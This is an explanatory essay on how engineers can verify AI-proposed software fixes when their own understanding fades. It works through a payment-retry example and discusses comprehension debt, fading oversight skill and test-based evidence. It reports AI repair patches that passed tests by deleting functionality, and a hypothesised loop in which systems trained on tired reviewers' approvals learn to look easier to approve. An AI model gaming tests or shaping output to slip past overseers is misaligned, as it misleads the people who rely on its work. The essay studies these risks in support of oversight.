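# When people can no longer check a fix proposed by AI: tests of understanding and what to do when they fail

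## What it takes to check a fix that someone else wrote

AI systems now write many of the changes that organisations make to their software and other engineered systems. An AI-proposed fix is one such change, meant to correct a fault. A person, the approver, usually has to agree to it before it goes into use. The approver's job is verification, which means finding out, before anyone relies on the fix, whether it does what it should without causing harm.

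An online shop runs a payment service, a program that sends the charge for each order to an outside card processor. A few times a week, a customer complains that the shop charged them twice. If the processor does not answer within ten seconds, the service sends the charge again, up to three times. Each request carries a label called an idempotency key. If the processor receives a key it has already handled, it returns its first answer and does not act again. The service currently makes a new key for every attempt. An AI coding tool proposes a one-line change that builds the key from the order number, so that all attempts to charge for an order share a key. The change passes all the tests. The colleague who designed the service left last year, and the engineer on duty must approve or reject the fix.

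Ordinary failures such as timeouts and crashes can leave a payment in an uncertain state and produce duplicate charges, as the payments company Stripe explains in *Because nobody likes being charged twice*. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a key that lets a client safely repeat a request after a connection error.

First, the engineer has to know the cause of the fault. The proposed line assumes that the first charge sometimes goes through but the answer gets lost. That is plausible, but a double click on the "pay" button could also charge a customer twice. The double click would create two orders with different order numbers, and the new line would not prevent the second charge. The engineer can tell the two causes apart by checking the records, because lost answers leave pairs of charges under one order number, about ten seconds apart.

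She also has to know why the change removes the cause. The retry now uses the same key as the first attempt, so the processor returns its stored answer instead of charging again. This works only if the processor keeps keys for longer than the retries last.

She also has to check everything else that depends on the rule. Suppose the processor declines a customer's card, and he tops up his account and tries again. His order number is the same, so the key is too, and the processor returns the stored refusal however often he tries. The timing of retries also matters. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes the "thundering herd", in which all clients retry at once against a single server. Stripe's own library spaces out its retries with growing, partly random waits. She has to confirm that the proposed line leaves the timing unchanged, which it does.

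Last, she has to know how to undo the fix. Putting the old line back takes a minute, but she must first wait for the retries under way to finish. Otherwise, an order's first attempt could go out under the new key and its retry under an old-style one, and the customer would pay twice. Putting the old line back also won't bring back the customers who gave up after a stored refusal.

Very little of this is visible in the changed line. She could read that line perfectly and still miss the declined card.

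### Understanding and evidence

One way to check the fix is to trace why it works, from the lost answer to the repeated key to the charge that never happens, and ask at each step what could break. This is checking by understanding, where understanding means being able to explain how the system works, predict what it will do and intervene when it goes wrong.

To check by evidence, the engineer looks at results instead. She can run tests, ask for a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification, or apply the fix to one order in a hundred for a week and count the duplicates. None of this requires her to know why the fix works. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI tools for software engineering, described a routine of giving the bug to the AI, asking it to analyse and repair the fault, and then running regression tests,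 which check whether things that used to work still do.

Evidence that a fix works covers only the cases somebody thought to try. If no test includes a customer who pays again after a payment is refused, passing every test doesn't show that the fix works for that customer. Osmani (2026) notes in *Comprehension Debt*, an essay on AI-written code, that nobody can write a test for behaviour they never thought to specify. The week's trial might expose the problem, but only if someone counts failed payments as well as duplicates.

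Someone who understands a system can predict how a fix will behave in cases nobody has tried. But people can be wrong about how their own systems work, and a false explanation of the lost answers can be just as convincing as a true one. So a careful engineer also runs trials. She uses her understanding to choose which ones to run, and a surprising result shows her that she understood less than she thought. People disagree about how far she could rely on trial results without understanding the fix.

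### How the ability to check disappears

Suppose the retry fix is one of forty changes waiting for review that evening. The engineer could work through any one of them in an hour, but she doesn't have time for all forty. Osmani writes that senior engineers used to review code faster than juniors could write it, but a junior with an AI tool can now produce code faster than a senior can examine it. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, most of them articles by working engineers, and found the same complaint, with reviews becoming less thorough as a result.

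The remedy here is fewer changes, smaller changes, or more hours of reading, since training the engineer would do little to shorten her queue. One engineer in that review never generates more code than can be checked in one sitting. A team can also read critical code more closely than the rest. A 2026 article from the technical publisher O'Reilly recommends reading every line of code that moves money and inspecting only the design of noncritical utilities. Under that rule, the retry fix would get a full reading.

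Now suppose she has a whole week to check one change, but it is too hard for her to understand. The AI tool has replaced the retry rule with a scheme for coordinating several servers, and whether it works depends on the order in which messages arrive. More time helps only a little. She can ask for a simpler fix, find a reader with the right expertise, or base the decision on evidence. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports that coding agents produced code faster than developers could understand it, and that the code itself was hard to follow.

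A reviewer may be unable to check even a short change, with no others waiting, if nobody left at the company remembers how the system was meant to work, such as whether each order should have only one payment. She may have known two years ago but not worked on the service since. Making changes smaller won't bring that knowledge back, and a clever outsider would lack it too. Someone has to learn the system again, or the people who know it have to stay in practice.

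A crude way to tell these situations apart is to give the approver one waiting change and a free day to check it. If she can check it, the problem is the long queue. If she can't but someone who knows the system could, she doesn't know the system well enough. If even the people who know the system best can't, the change is too hard to check. Teams will often have a mixture of these problems, since a long queue encourages shallow reading and people who read shallowly learn little about the system.

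### Naur and Bainbridge

Missing knowledge is the least visible of these troubles, and two papers from the 1980s explain most of what people now say about it.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the primary product of programming is the theory that programmers build of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program's text is secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity when she can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is. She can also respond sensibly to a request for change, because she sees which existing feature the request resembles. Naur held that rules cannot capture this sense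 of resemblance, just as they cannot capture how people recognise faces, so no documentation can fully pass it on.

His main case concerned a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases B proposed patches that would have wrecked the design and that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it useless.

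Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the correct behaviour. Some fit the theory and others are foreign patches, and Naur thought that only a person who has the theory can tell which is which. For example, the shop could stop the double charges with a key built from the order number. It could also make a new key each time the customer presses "pay" and reuse it for the retries, or look up past charges before sending another. All three fixes might pass the same tests, but which one keeps working when the shop starts selling subscriptions depends on what the program's designer meant by an order.

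Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, but its death becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and no one can respond intelligently. He declared it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, which is more than his evidence supports. He offers two cases, which he knew directly or from people involved, and in neither did a team try to revive a dead program and fail. His evidence better supports the weaker claim that program text and documentation leave out things a safe change requires, and that alone makes the work difficult for the engineer on duty.

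People can also lose the theory without leaving. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that automation leaves the human operator with two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs require skill, but automation takes away the practice that maintains it. Manual skills deteriorate without use. People retrieve knowledge well only if they retrieve it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need more skill than before, because a takeover usually comes when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day had once run plants by hand, and that later operators would not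 have that experience.

Bainbridge also saw that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the person has no good basis even for that, and she called the task impossible. She concluded that where a person must monitor the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. An engineer who asks for a plainer fix is likewise asking for one they can follow.

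In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, who manages software incidents, applies the argument to outages. Engineers automate a task and then, in an emergency, cannot remember the command that does it by hand. The argument applies less closely to approving a fix, because a plant operator may have only seconds to act, while the engineer on duty can refuse the retry fix and look again in the morning. The point about practice still applies. An engineer who spent years writing payment code can draw on that experience when she reviews an AI tool's work, and it is not obvious where her successor will get the equivalent. Bainbridge did not study programmers, though, so we would need measurements to know whether their checking has suffered.

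### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between what a system contains and what anyone understands of it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces the metaphor to Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing money. His idea, technical debt, refers to faults in the code, but comprehension debt can build up even when the code is good.

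Every large system contains plenty of code that nobody understands, and that alone is no cause for alarm. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) uses a narrower measure of debt, the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand to maintain and modify its code. By this measure, a team can use AI heavily without taking on much debt, but one critical component that nobody understands can create a great deal. The narrower measure is more useful to someone approving a fix. The payment service may contain ten thousand lines that nobody has read, but the engineer's difficulty is with the few dozen around the retry rule.

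The related term "cognitive debt" spread after a blog post of 9 February 2026 by Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria. Storey (2026) described a student team that, by week seven or eight of a course, could not make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she defines cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time, and points out that software never required any one person to understand all of it.

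Others use the terms differently. Oertel and colleagues define an individual version, in which a person doesn't understand a system well enough for a specific task. They also cite a brain-recording study of essay writers in which "cognitive debt" meant weaker mental engagement. Tavantzis and colleagues find that recent research tends to use "comprehension" for the individual and "cognitive" for the group, but Osmani treats the two as synonyms.

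Both terms were in wide use among practitioners by the spring of 2026. In response to Storey's post, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had added whole features by prompting, without reviewing the code, and found himself lost in his own projects (Willison 2026). The consultancy Thoughtworks included *Codebase cognitive debt* (2026) in its April survey of technology trends with the rating "Caution". Stack Overflow's chief technology officer adopted the other term in TechRadar's *The rise of "comprehension debt" in the age of AI coding*. But the number of sources that Tavantzis and colleagues collected peaked in March, the month after Storey's post, and many were responses to it, so they should not count as independent reports.

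Several commenters told Storey that the problem was simply poor engineering, and that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and thorough testing would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes new structure so easy to produce that even a disciplined team has to hold back for its understanding to keep up. Naur's compiler supports both sides to a degree, since it decayed long before AI tools were available.

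Accounts also differ on whether teams notice the debt as they take it on. Osmani thinks they mostly do not, because it builds up over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine. The teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* knew they were putting off understanding and carried on while the code worked. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), students accepted code they did not understand in one stage of a project and got stuck when a later stage required them to change it. Teams can only decide what to do about the gaps they know about, and they won't find the others until someone looks, because the code runs and the tests pass either way.

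## The view that nobody should approve a fix they cannot explain

Some engineers and researchers would say that the engineer on duty should not approve the retry fix if she cannot explain why the new line stops the double charges, however many tests it passes. The rest of the company takes her approval to mean that someone has judged the change and will answer for it. If she doesn't understand the change, nobody has judged it, even if the fix turns out to work.

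The software engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) writes in *Coding is NOT solved*, "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." Nobody can fine or jail an AI tool, so a person has to be accountable for its work, and that person needs to understand the system to repair it when the tool's work fails. Ewerlöf would let people skip reading the code of small personal programs, prototypes, and throwaway scripts whose results anyone can check by eye. He also exempts AI used as a weapon, where damage is the aim. Elsewhere, he thinks the effort should depend on how much harm a failure could do, how far it could spread, and how soon somebody would notice. The retry fix is a bad candidate for skipping because it handles money, every customer depends on it, and a stored refusal looks like an ordinary declined card, so weeks might pass before anyone noticed.

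The rule also protects the approver. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see that something needs doing and has the control to do it. An engineer who can block any change but cannot tell which ones to block has control without enough understanding. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they have no real means to prevent.

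### Why AI help might demand more understanding

The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that an engineer with an AI tool needs to know more than she would without it.

If the engineer had to write the retry fix herself without understanding the payment service, she would probably get stuck, and that would show her that she had more to learn. Spinellis calls this a control gate. When an AI tool writes the line and the tests pass, the gate is gone. She has to judge both the code and whether she understands it, and nothing in the process corrects her if she is wrong about her understanding.

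Psychologists have found that people are often bad at this kind of self-assessment. Spinellis cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the skill to see their own mistakes. He infers that junior programmers are at greater risk of accepting faulty code. He also cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand mechanisms in much more detail than they do. Researchers found this by testing how well students could explain devices such as a sewing machine, a can opener and a photocopier. The gap is wider for explanations than for facts or procedures, so it is likely to affect someone who has to explain a retry rule.

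A language model builds code from likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look right. This can make its mistakes harder to spot than those of a tired or confused programmer, which a colleague may catch by thinking differently. People also trust automated systems more than they should, which is called automation bias. They accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the system didn't flag. The engineer reviewing the retry fix could wrongly accept the order number as the key, and never think of the declined card because the tool didn't mention it.

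Spinellis borrows most of this evidence from other fields. He suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth "could well apply" to code, but he doesn't show that it does. The old safeguard also let many poor fixes through, including the patches that Naur's group B proposed. Still, the engineer has lost an easy way to notice her own ignorance, and her feeling that she understands is a poor replacement. Spinellis ends by advising reviewers to be more vigilant, but his own argument suggests that this won't be enough, because a reviewer who wrongly believes she understands a fix sees no reason to look harder. She would do better with a check that someone else runs.

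### How overseeing can wear down the overseer

Even an engineer who understands the payment service today may not understand it next year. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer." They apply Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as searching records, editing files and running tests.

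An agent working on the double charges might read thousands of records, try several fixes, and ask for permission repeatedly. The engineer has to follow its plan, judge each request, and anticipate what could go wrong, all while doing her own work. After enough requests, people approve them without much attention and take other shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. Meanwhile, the developers get less of the practice that would help them see when a shortcut is unsafe.

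Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers of AI systems often use people's approvals to train and evaluate them. A tired reviewer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If training counts her approval as a success, the system's next version may produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. They present this loop as a possibility and offer no measurements of it in a working system.

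They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, but an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and agents are changing too quickly for people to form stable habits. The reply is reasonable, but some of the evidence for it is weak, including developers' own accounts of losing concentration and the brain-recording study of essay writers mentioned earlier, which did not involve reviewing code. The older research on automation better supports the general claim that skills fade without practice.

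Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them, to have people regularly do the work without AI, and to keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the reviewer's role. They don't propose a ban on approving unexplained changes. But if they are right about how skills fade, anyone who wants such a ban will have to check approvers repeatedly, because an engineer's good explanation in January is weak evidence of what she could explain in December.

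### When nobody would notice the mistake

The shop will at least hear from customers if its fix goes wrong. Some writers on AI safety argue that researchers in their field can't count on such complaints and so should understand the code that runs their experiments. AI companies use safety research to help decide whether to release a model, so a hidden mistake in an experiment could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

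Many researchers now write a specification of an experiment, have an AI agent turn it into code, and look at the results. The specification never covers everything, so when researchers discover halfway through that the data are lopsided or that a calculation becomes unstable, they have to decide what the experiment should do about it. Someone also has to judge whether the code does what the researchers meant, because most experiments have no equivalent of the software that can check mathematical proofs written in a suitable formal language. The agent's documentation can guide that person through the code, but it isn't independent evidence of what the code does.

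Repeated rounds of testing and correction, which defenders of automation say will remove the errors, can remove only those that the team's measurements detect. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in the scoring code that inflates one training method's scores. The tests check only that data pass from each step to the next, so they succeed, and the team adopts the method. If the mistake had lowered the scores, someone would probably have looked for a bug. Researchers investigate disappointing results more eagerly than welcome ones, so the errors that survive will tend to be those that produced welcome results.

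This seems to be the best part of the argument, and it applies well beyond safety research. A shop manager who sees the duplicate charges disappear has little reason to look for refused payments. But the argument doesn't prove that someone must understand the code, because a second team could expose the mistake by writing the scoring code from scratch, without reading the original. The people who make the argument accept that understanding the code isn't sufficient either. Nobody can predict how a trained model will behave by reading the code that trained it, so experiments remain the main evidence. They want experts to read the most important code so that researchers know what an experiment measured, and they think anyone who would rely on automatic checks alone should first show that those checks catch such errors.

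### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

If understanding matters and can fade, an organisation needs to know the minimum its people must keep. In *Position*, a paper first posted in January, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", which they define as "the minimum comprehension required to preserve oversight, autonomy, and accountable participation" when people work with AI. The level depends on the job. A doctor needs to notice contradictions in a diagnosis, while a software developer needs to know the assumptions behind a system, how it can fail and the intentions behind its design.

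They describe three dimensions. Verification capacity is a person's ability to look for errors in an AI's answer, including contradictions that fluent wording hides. Interaction that preserves comprehension concerns the tool's design. For example, before an AI tool shows the engineer the new line, it might ask her what she thinks causes the double charges and what must stay true after the fix. Institutional support includes time for checking, incentives that don't reward speed alone, and a requirement that people show they have the relevant knowledge before they take responsibility for approvals.

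Only the first of these describes what a person can do. The other two are ways to preserve that ability. The engineer's employer could buy a well-designed tool and adopt an excellent policy, and she might still not know why the service retries a charge. Lin and colleagues define the threshold more precisely with a different list, which is more useful to someone designing a test. The approver must be able to check more than whether an answer looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop or pass the decision to someone else. They hold that strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another.

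For software, they suggest four kinds of check, all without AI assistance. A developer can walk through the code and explain its invariants (the conditions that must always hold, such as "no order is charged twice"), diagnose a planted bug, give her reasons before extending a piece of code, or trace the causes of an incident. They exclude AI because a score achieved with its help partly measures the AI, and they want to know whether she can still reason when it is missing or wrong. They don't object to her using it in daily work. A sign that a developer has fallen below the threshold is that she can only hand the problem back to the AI when something breaks.

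Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding drops below the threshold. While everything runs normally, the AI makes up for what people have forgotten, and they notice the gap only when something unusual happens and they have to work out why. This explains why an organisation might discover the problem suddenly, but it doesn't show that the ability itself disappears suddenly. The paper's diagram of a falling line crossing a threshold isn't based on measurements. Approvers could just as well get a little worse each year and miss slightly more faults. In that case there would be no natural threshold, and the organisation would have to set a pass mark by deciding how many missed faults it will tolerate.

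The paper doesn't say how many planted bugs an approver should find, how quickly she should find them, or how often to test her. Lin and colleagues answer the complaint that their idea is too abstract by calling it "abstract by design", so that each field can fill in the details. They leave the detailed account of what counts as understanding to future research.

### What Article 14 requires

Law is one place to look for the missing level. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. Most of the article concerns how companies design and supply these systems. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard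 or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

The article comes closest to a rule about sign-off in its requirements for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, asylum and border work.

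None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

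Even after those dates, Article 14 won't directly govern the engineer's approval of the retry fix. A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Writing software is not among them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the critical infrastructure category covers AI intended as a safety component. The 2026 regulation narrowed that term, and its preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or automation, which describes an ordinary coding tool.

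If the code being fixed belongs to a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, Article 14 would cover the people who oversee the ranking while the system is in use. An engineer who approves a change to the code is doing a different job, although the Act's separate requirements on risk and quality management may affect how the company handles the change.

The article would also be little help as a model, because it concerns the overseer's understanding of the AI system, which for the engineer would mean the coding tool. She could know what the tool does badly and still know nothing about the payment service. The article also doesn't set a required level of understanding. For general AI literacy, the 2026 regulation says explicitly that companies don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI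 Regulation?* (2025) says that tests of compliance could range from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A company might complete a checklist without learning whether its overseers could catch mistakes.

### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

The obvious objection is that engineers have always approved changes to systems they only partly understood, and those systems mostly kept working. As Storey noted, software never required any one person to understand all of it. If the rule demands complete understanding, nobody could have approved any change for decades.

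Lin and colleagues want developers to know enough to explain, verify and intervene, but they say explicitly that a developer needn't memorise syntax or be able to do the whole job by hand. For the retry fix, the engineer can ignore most of the payment service, as long as she knows the retry rule and what depends on it.

She doesn't have to know all of this alone, either. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as work that an organisation can divide among several people, with operators watching individual results and experts handling the difficult cases. The engineer can ask someone in accounts, who may know that customers often retry a declined card. But somebody has to put the pieces together. If five people each understand one piece and assume that the others have checked the rest, no one has considered the whole fix.

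A further reply to the objection is that when people wrote the changes, the author of a fix usually had some explanation of it, which a reviewer could ask for. The explanation might be wrong, as group B's were, but a colleague could question it. When an AI proposes the fix, there may be no person who has ever had an explanation. The engineer can ask the tool for one, but she can't judge it without knowing something about the service herself. So the history of partial understanding is less reassuring than it looks, because in most of those systems somebody understood each change.

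A milder position keeps human judgement without requiring the approver to explain every step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, start by supposing that an AI system could leave exactly the same record whether it has kept to its goal or drifted from it. A monitor that sees only the record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which can look perfect whether or not the cited work exists, so the only way to find out is to search for the work elsewhere.

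The retry fix has a similar gap. Its code and test results can't show what the shop means by an order, so someone has to state it. Li and colleagues conclude that people must keep the authority to set and revise goals, but that automatic checks can do routine work once somebody has validated them. Whoever signs off needs evidence, time and the power to act. On this view, the engineer could approve the line without tracing how it works if someone with authority had defined an order and a trustworthy check had tested the fix against that definition. The logical point shows that human judgement is needed somewhere, but not that the approver has to supply it.

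### How much is enough?

The threshold answers the objection about whole systems, but it is incomplete as a general standard. Lin and colleagues define it as the least understanding that makes oversight meaningful. That definition is circular unless an organisation has a separate way to tell whether oversight is meaningful. Gaube and colleagues provide one by judging oversight on how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. But harm is a slow and noisy measure for a single team, which could have poor oversight and still avoid harm for a year by luck. Planting faults and checking whether the team finds them would give a faster answer, if finding planted faults is a fair guide to finding real ones. A separate difficulty is whether anyone can measure understanding well enough.

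A team can still define "enough" for one part of its own system. Before anyone reviews the retry fix, people who know the payment service could write down what an approver must be able to explain, which failures she must predict and how she would undo the change. They could ask, for example, what happens when a customer tops up a declined card and tries again. An engineer who can't answer would know what to find out, and an outsider could ask her the same questions in a comprehension audit. These questions wouldn't set a universal threshold, but they are specific enough that someone could fail to answer them.

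The rule also depends on finding people who know the service, and the designer of this one has left. Lin and colleagues would have the engineer escalate a decision she can't make, which works only if a manager or peer can make it. Refusing the fix also harms customers, who will go on paying twice while she learns. An organisation that adopts the rule therefore has to say in advance who may approve an urgent fix that nobody can explain, and how long the fix may stay in use before somebody must be able to explain it.

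## The view that tests, proofs and agreed rules can replace understanding

The engineer on duty already trusts the compiler that translates the payment service's code, a large program she has never read. If it mistranslated the retry rule, customers could pay twice even if she had read the new line carefully. Yet nobody thinks that not having studied the compiler makes her approval worthless. People who believe that evidence can replace understanding ask why she should have to understand a line written by an AI coding tool.

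Programmers have good reasons to trust compilers. A programming language has a written definition, so anyone can check whether a compiler has translated a program correctly. Many thousands of teams use the same few compilers, and when one team reports a mistake, the repair reaches all of them. Researchers also look for mistakes deliberately. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, ran each through several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. Engineers reasonably kept using those compilers because ordinary programs rarely triggered the bugs.

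There is much less evidence for the retry fix. The English request, "stop the double charges", doesn't say what should happen after a card is declined. Only one shop will run the new line, so no one else will find its faults first. A compiler translates a program whose meaning a programmer has already settled, but the coding tool had to settle part of the meaning itself when it chose the order number as the key. So the comparison with compilers gives the engineer no reason to trust the tool's output unread. It does support the more modest claim that people can sensibly trust something they haven't read if they have enough evidence about it, and a team can try to collect that evidence for a single fix.

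Evidence also has some advantages over a reader. A test suite applies the same checks to the fortieth change of the evening as to the first. It also takes almost no effort to rerun, so a test for the declined card would still protect customers years after its author had left, whereas the designer of the payment service took most of what they knew with them. Medicine has long relied on evidence where understanding is incomplete. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although researchers still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Doctors trust them because they have watched what happens to a very large number of patients.

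Without good evidence to rely on, a team with forty changes waiting and one tired engineer will probably give each change only a quick glance. If reviewers miss a lot, which would need to be measured, requiring a human reader could leave the team less safe than requiring better tests.

### Managing by exception

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, described where this view leads in a July 2026 post called "Steps of AI Adoption". Rentier Digital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?*, a blog post about Cherny's scheme, lists five steps. At step 0, AI is not used for anything that matters. At step 1, a person works with one agent and makes every decision. At step 2, the person runs perhaps five to ten agents at once. At step 3, the agents review each other's work, routine changes are accepted automatically, and people handle the exceptions. At step 4, a person sets the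 aims for a thousand or more agents and checks outcomes instead of code.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that the safeguards at step 3 are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents. Cherny summarises step 4 as "you steer by intent and monitor by exception", with Claude itself starting most of the agents. He placed Anthropic at step 3 and moving towards step 4. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step includes a check that a person understands the work.

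Cherny's job already looks like this. *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Cherny writes detailed briefs for agents, monitors their progress and reviews summaries of what they changed. He told a conference audience in June that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning. *The Emerging "Harness Engineering" Playbook* describes a solo developer, Peter Steinberger, who made more than 6,600 changes in a month and ships code he doesn't read. It also describes a team at OpenAI that built a million-line internal product in five months without writing any of it by hand. Stripe merges over a thousand agent-written changes a week. Its agents also work without interruption, but a person reviews each finished change.

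Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* attributes the pressure for these arrangements to controls that were designed for people doing every step and no longer fit once agents write the code. Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that developers who hand over a whole task increasingly rely on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps that reproduce the fault. Most of these accounts come from people who build the tools or use them enthusiastically, and they report how much code the teams produced, which is weak evidence of how many faults got through.

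The safety of managing by exception depends on what the automatic checks can detect. Suppose the shop accepts routine changes automatically and alerts the engineer when a test fails or the number of errors jumps. The retry fix passes its tests, and a stored refusal looks like any other declined card, so she gets no alert.

### What a passing test suite establishes

A test runs the program on an input somebody chose and compares the result with an answer somebody wrote down. If the retry fix passes fifty tests, the engineer knows it hasn't broken whatever those tests cover, which is very useful in a service that people change every week.

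Passing tests is weaker evidence when the tool could see the tests and kept changing its code until they passed. Researchers on automated program repair ran into this problem long before language models could write code. GenProg, a well-known repair system, randomly deleted, copied or swapped statements in a faulty program and kept any version that passed the tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found correct repairs for two of the 105. Many of the patches had passed only because some test scripts checked that the program exited normally and ignored its output. The overwhelming majority of the patches amounted to deleting functionality.

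One such patch would stop a payment service from ever retrying. It would pass every test for double charges but lose an order whenever the processor was slow.

Language models write far more sensible patches than random editing does, so GenProg's score is weak evidence about today's tools. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has more recent evidence from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source projects. The benchmark counts a patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed. They also reviewed human-written patches, and didn't know which were which.

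Maintainers are not a perfect standard either. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, even though the projects had originally merged all of them. After adjusting for this, METR still found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. In a smaller 2025 comparison, METR's own staff had reviewed one model's work on 18 harder tasks and found that none of the test-passing patches they examined were ready to merge.

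Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the fault or broke other code, but others were only long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The share that misbehaved was therefore less than half, though clumsy code still makes the next change harder. The AI tools also had only one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a patch after comments, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the faults were small, and people had typically repaired them by changing about 17 lines. The projects were also well tested, probably at least as well as an ordinary company's payment service.

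Tests can also reject a good fix. OpenAI examined the tests in coding benchmarks and found that some were too strict because they were written to check for one particular change rather than for what any correct solution must do. A test for the retry fix might require the key to equal the order number, and so reject a better fix that makes a new key each time the customer presses "pay". METR checked 27 issues for this error and found a valid patch that the tests had rejected in only one, so the error may be uncommon, but a team that relies only on its tests won't find out how often it happens.

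### Comparing the new version with the old one

A team can get around some of these limits by running the old and new versions on the same recorded orders and comparing the results. Nobody has to write down the expected answers, because the old version supplies them. The recordings also include some things real customers did that no test writer would have imagined. Yang and colleagues used a related method on compilers, since if two compilers give different results for a program whose meaning is clear, at least one of them is wrong.

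The method works best for a rewrite, because the new version is supposed to behave exactly like the old one. A fix is supposed to change some behavior, so someone has to decide which differences are intended. On the shop's recorded orders, the engineer would expect pairs of charges ten seconds apart to become single charges. She might also find a customer whose first card payment failed and whose second went through under the old version but not under the new one. She would then have found the declined-card problem without having thought of it beforehand. Noticing a problem in a concrete case takes much less knowledge than predicting it.

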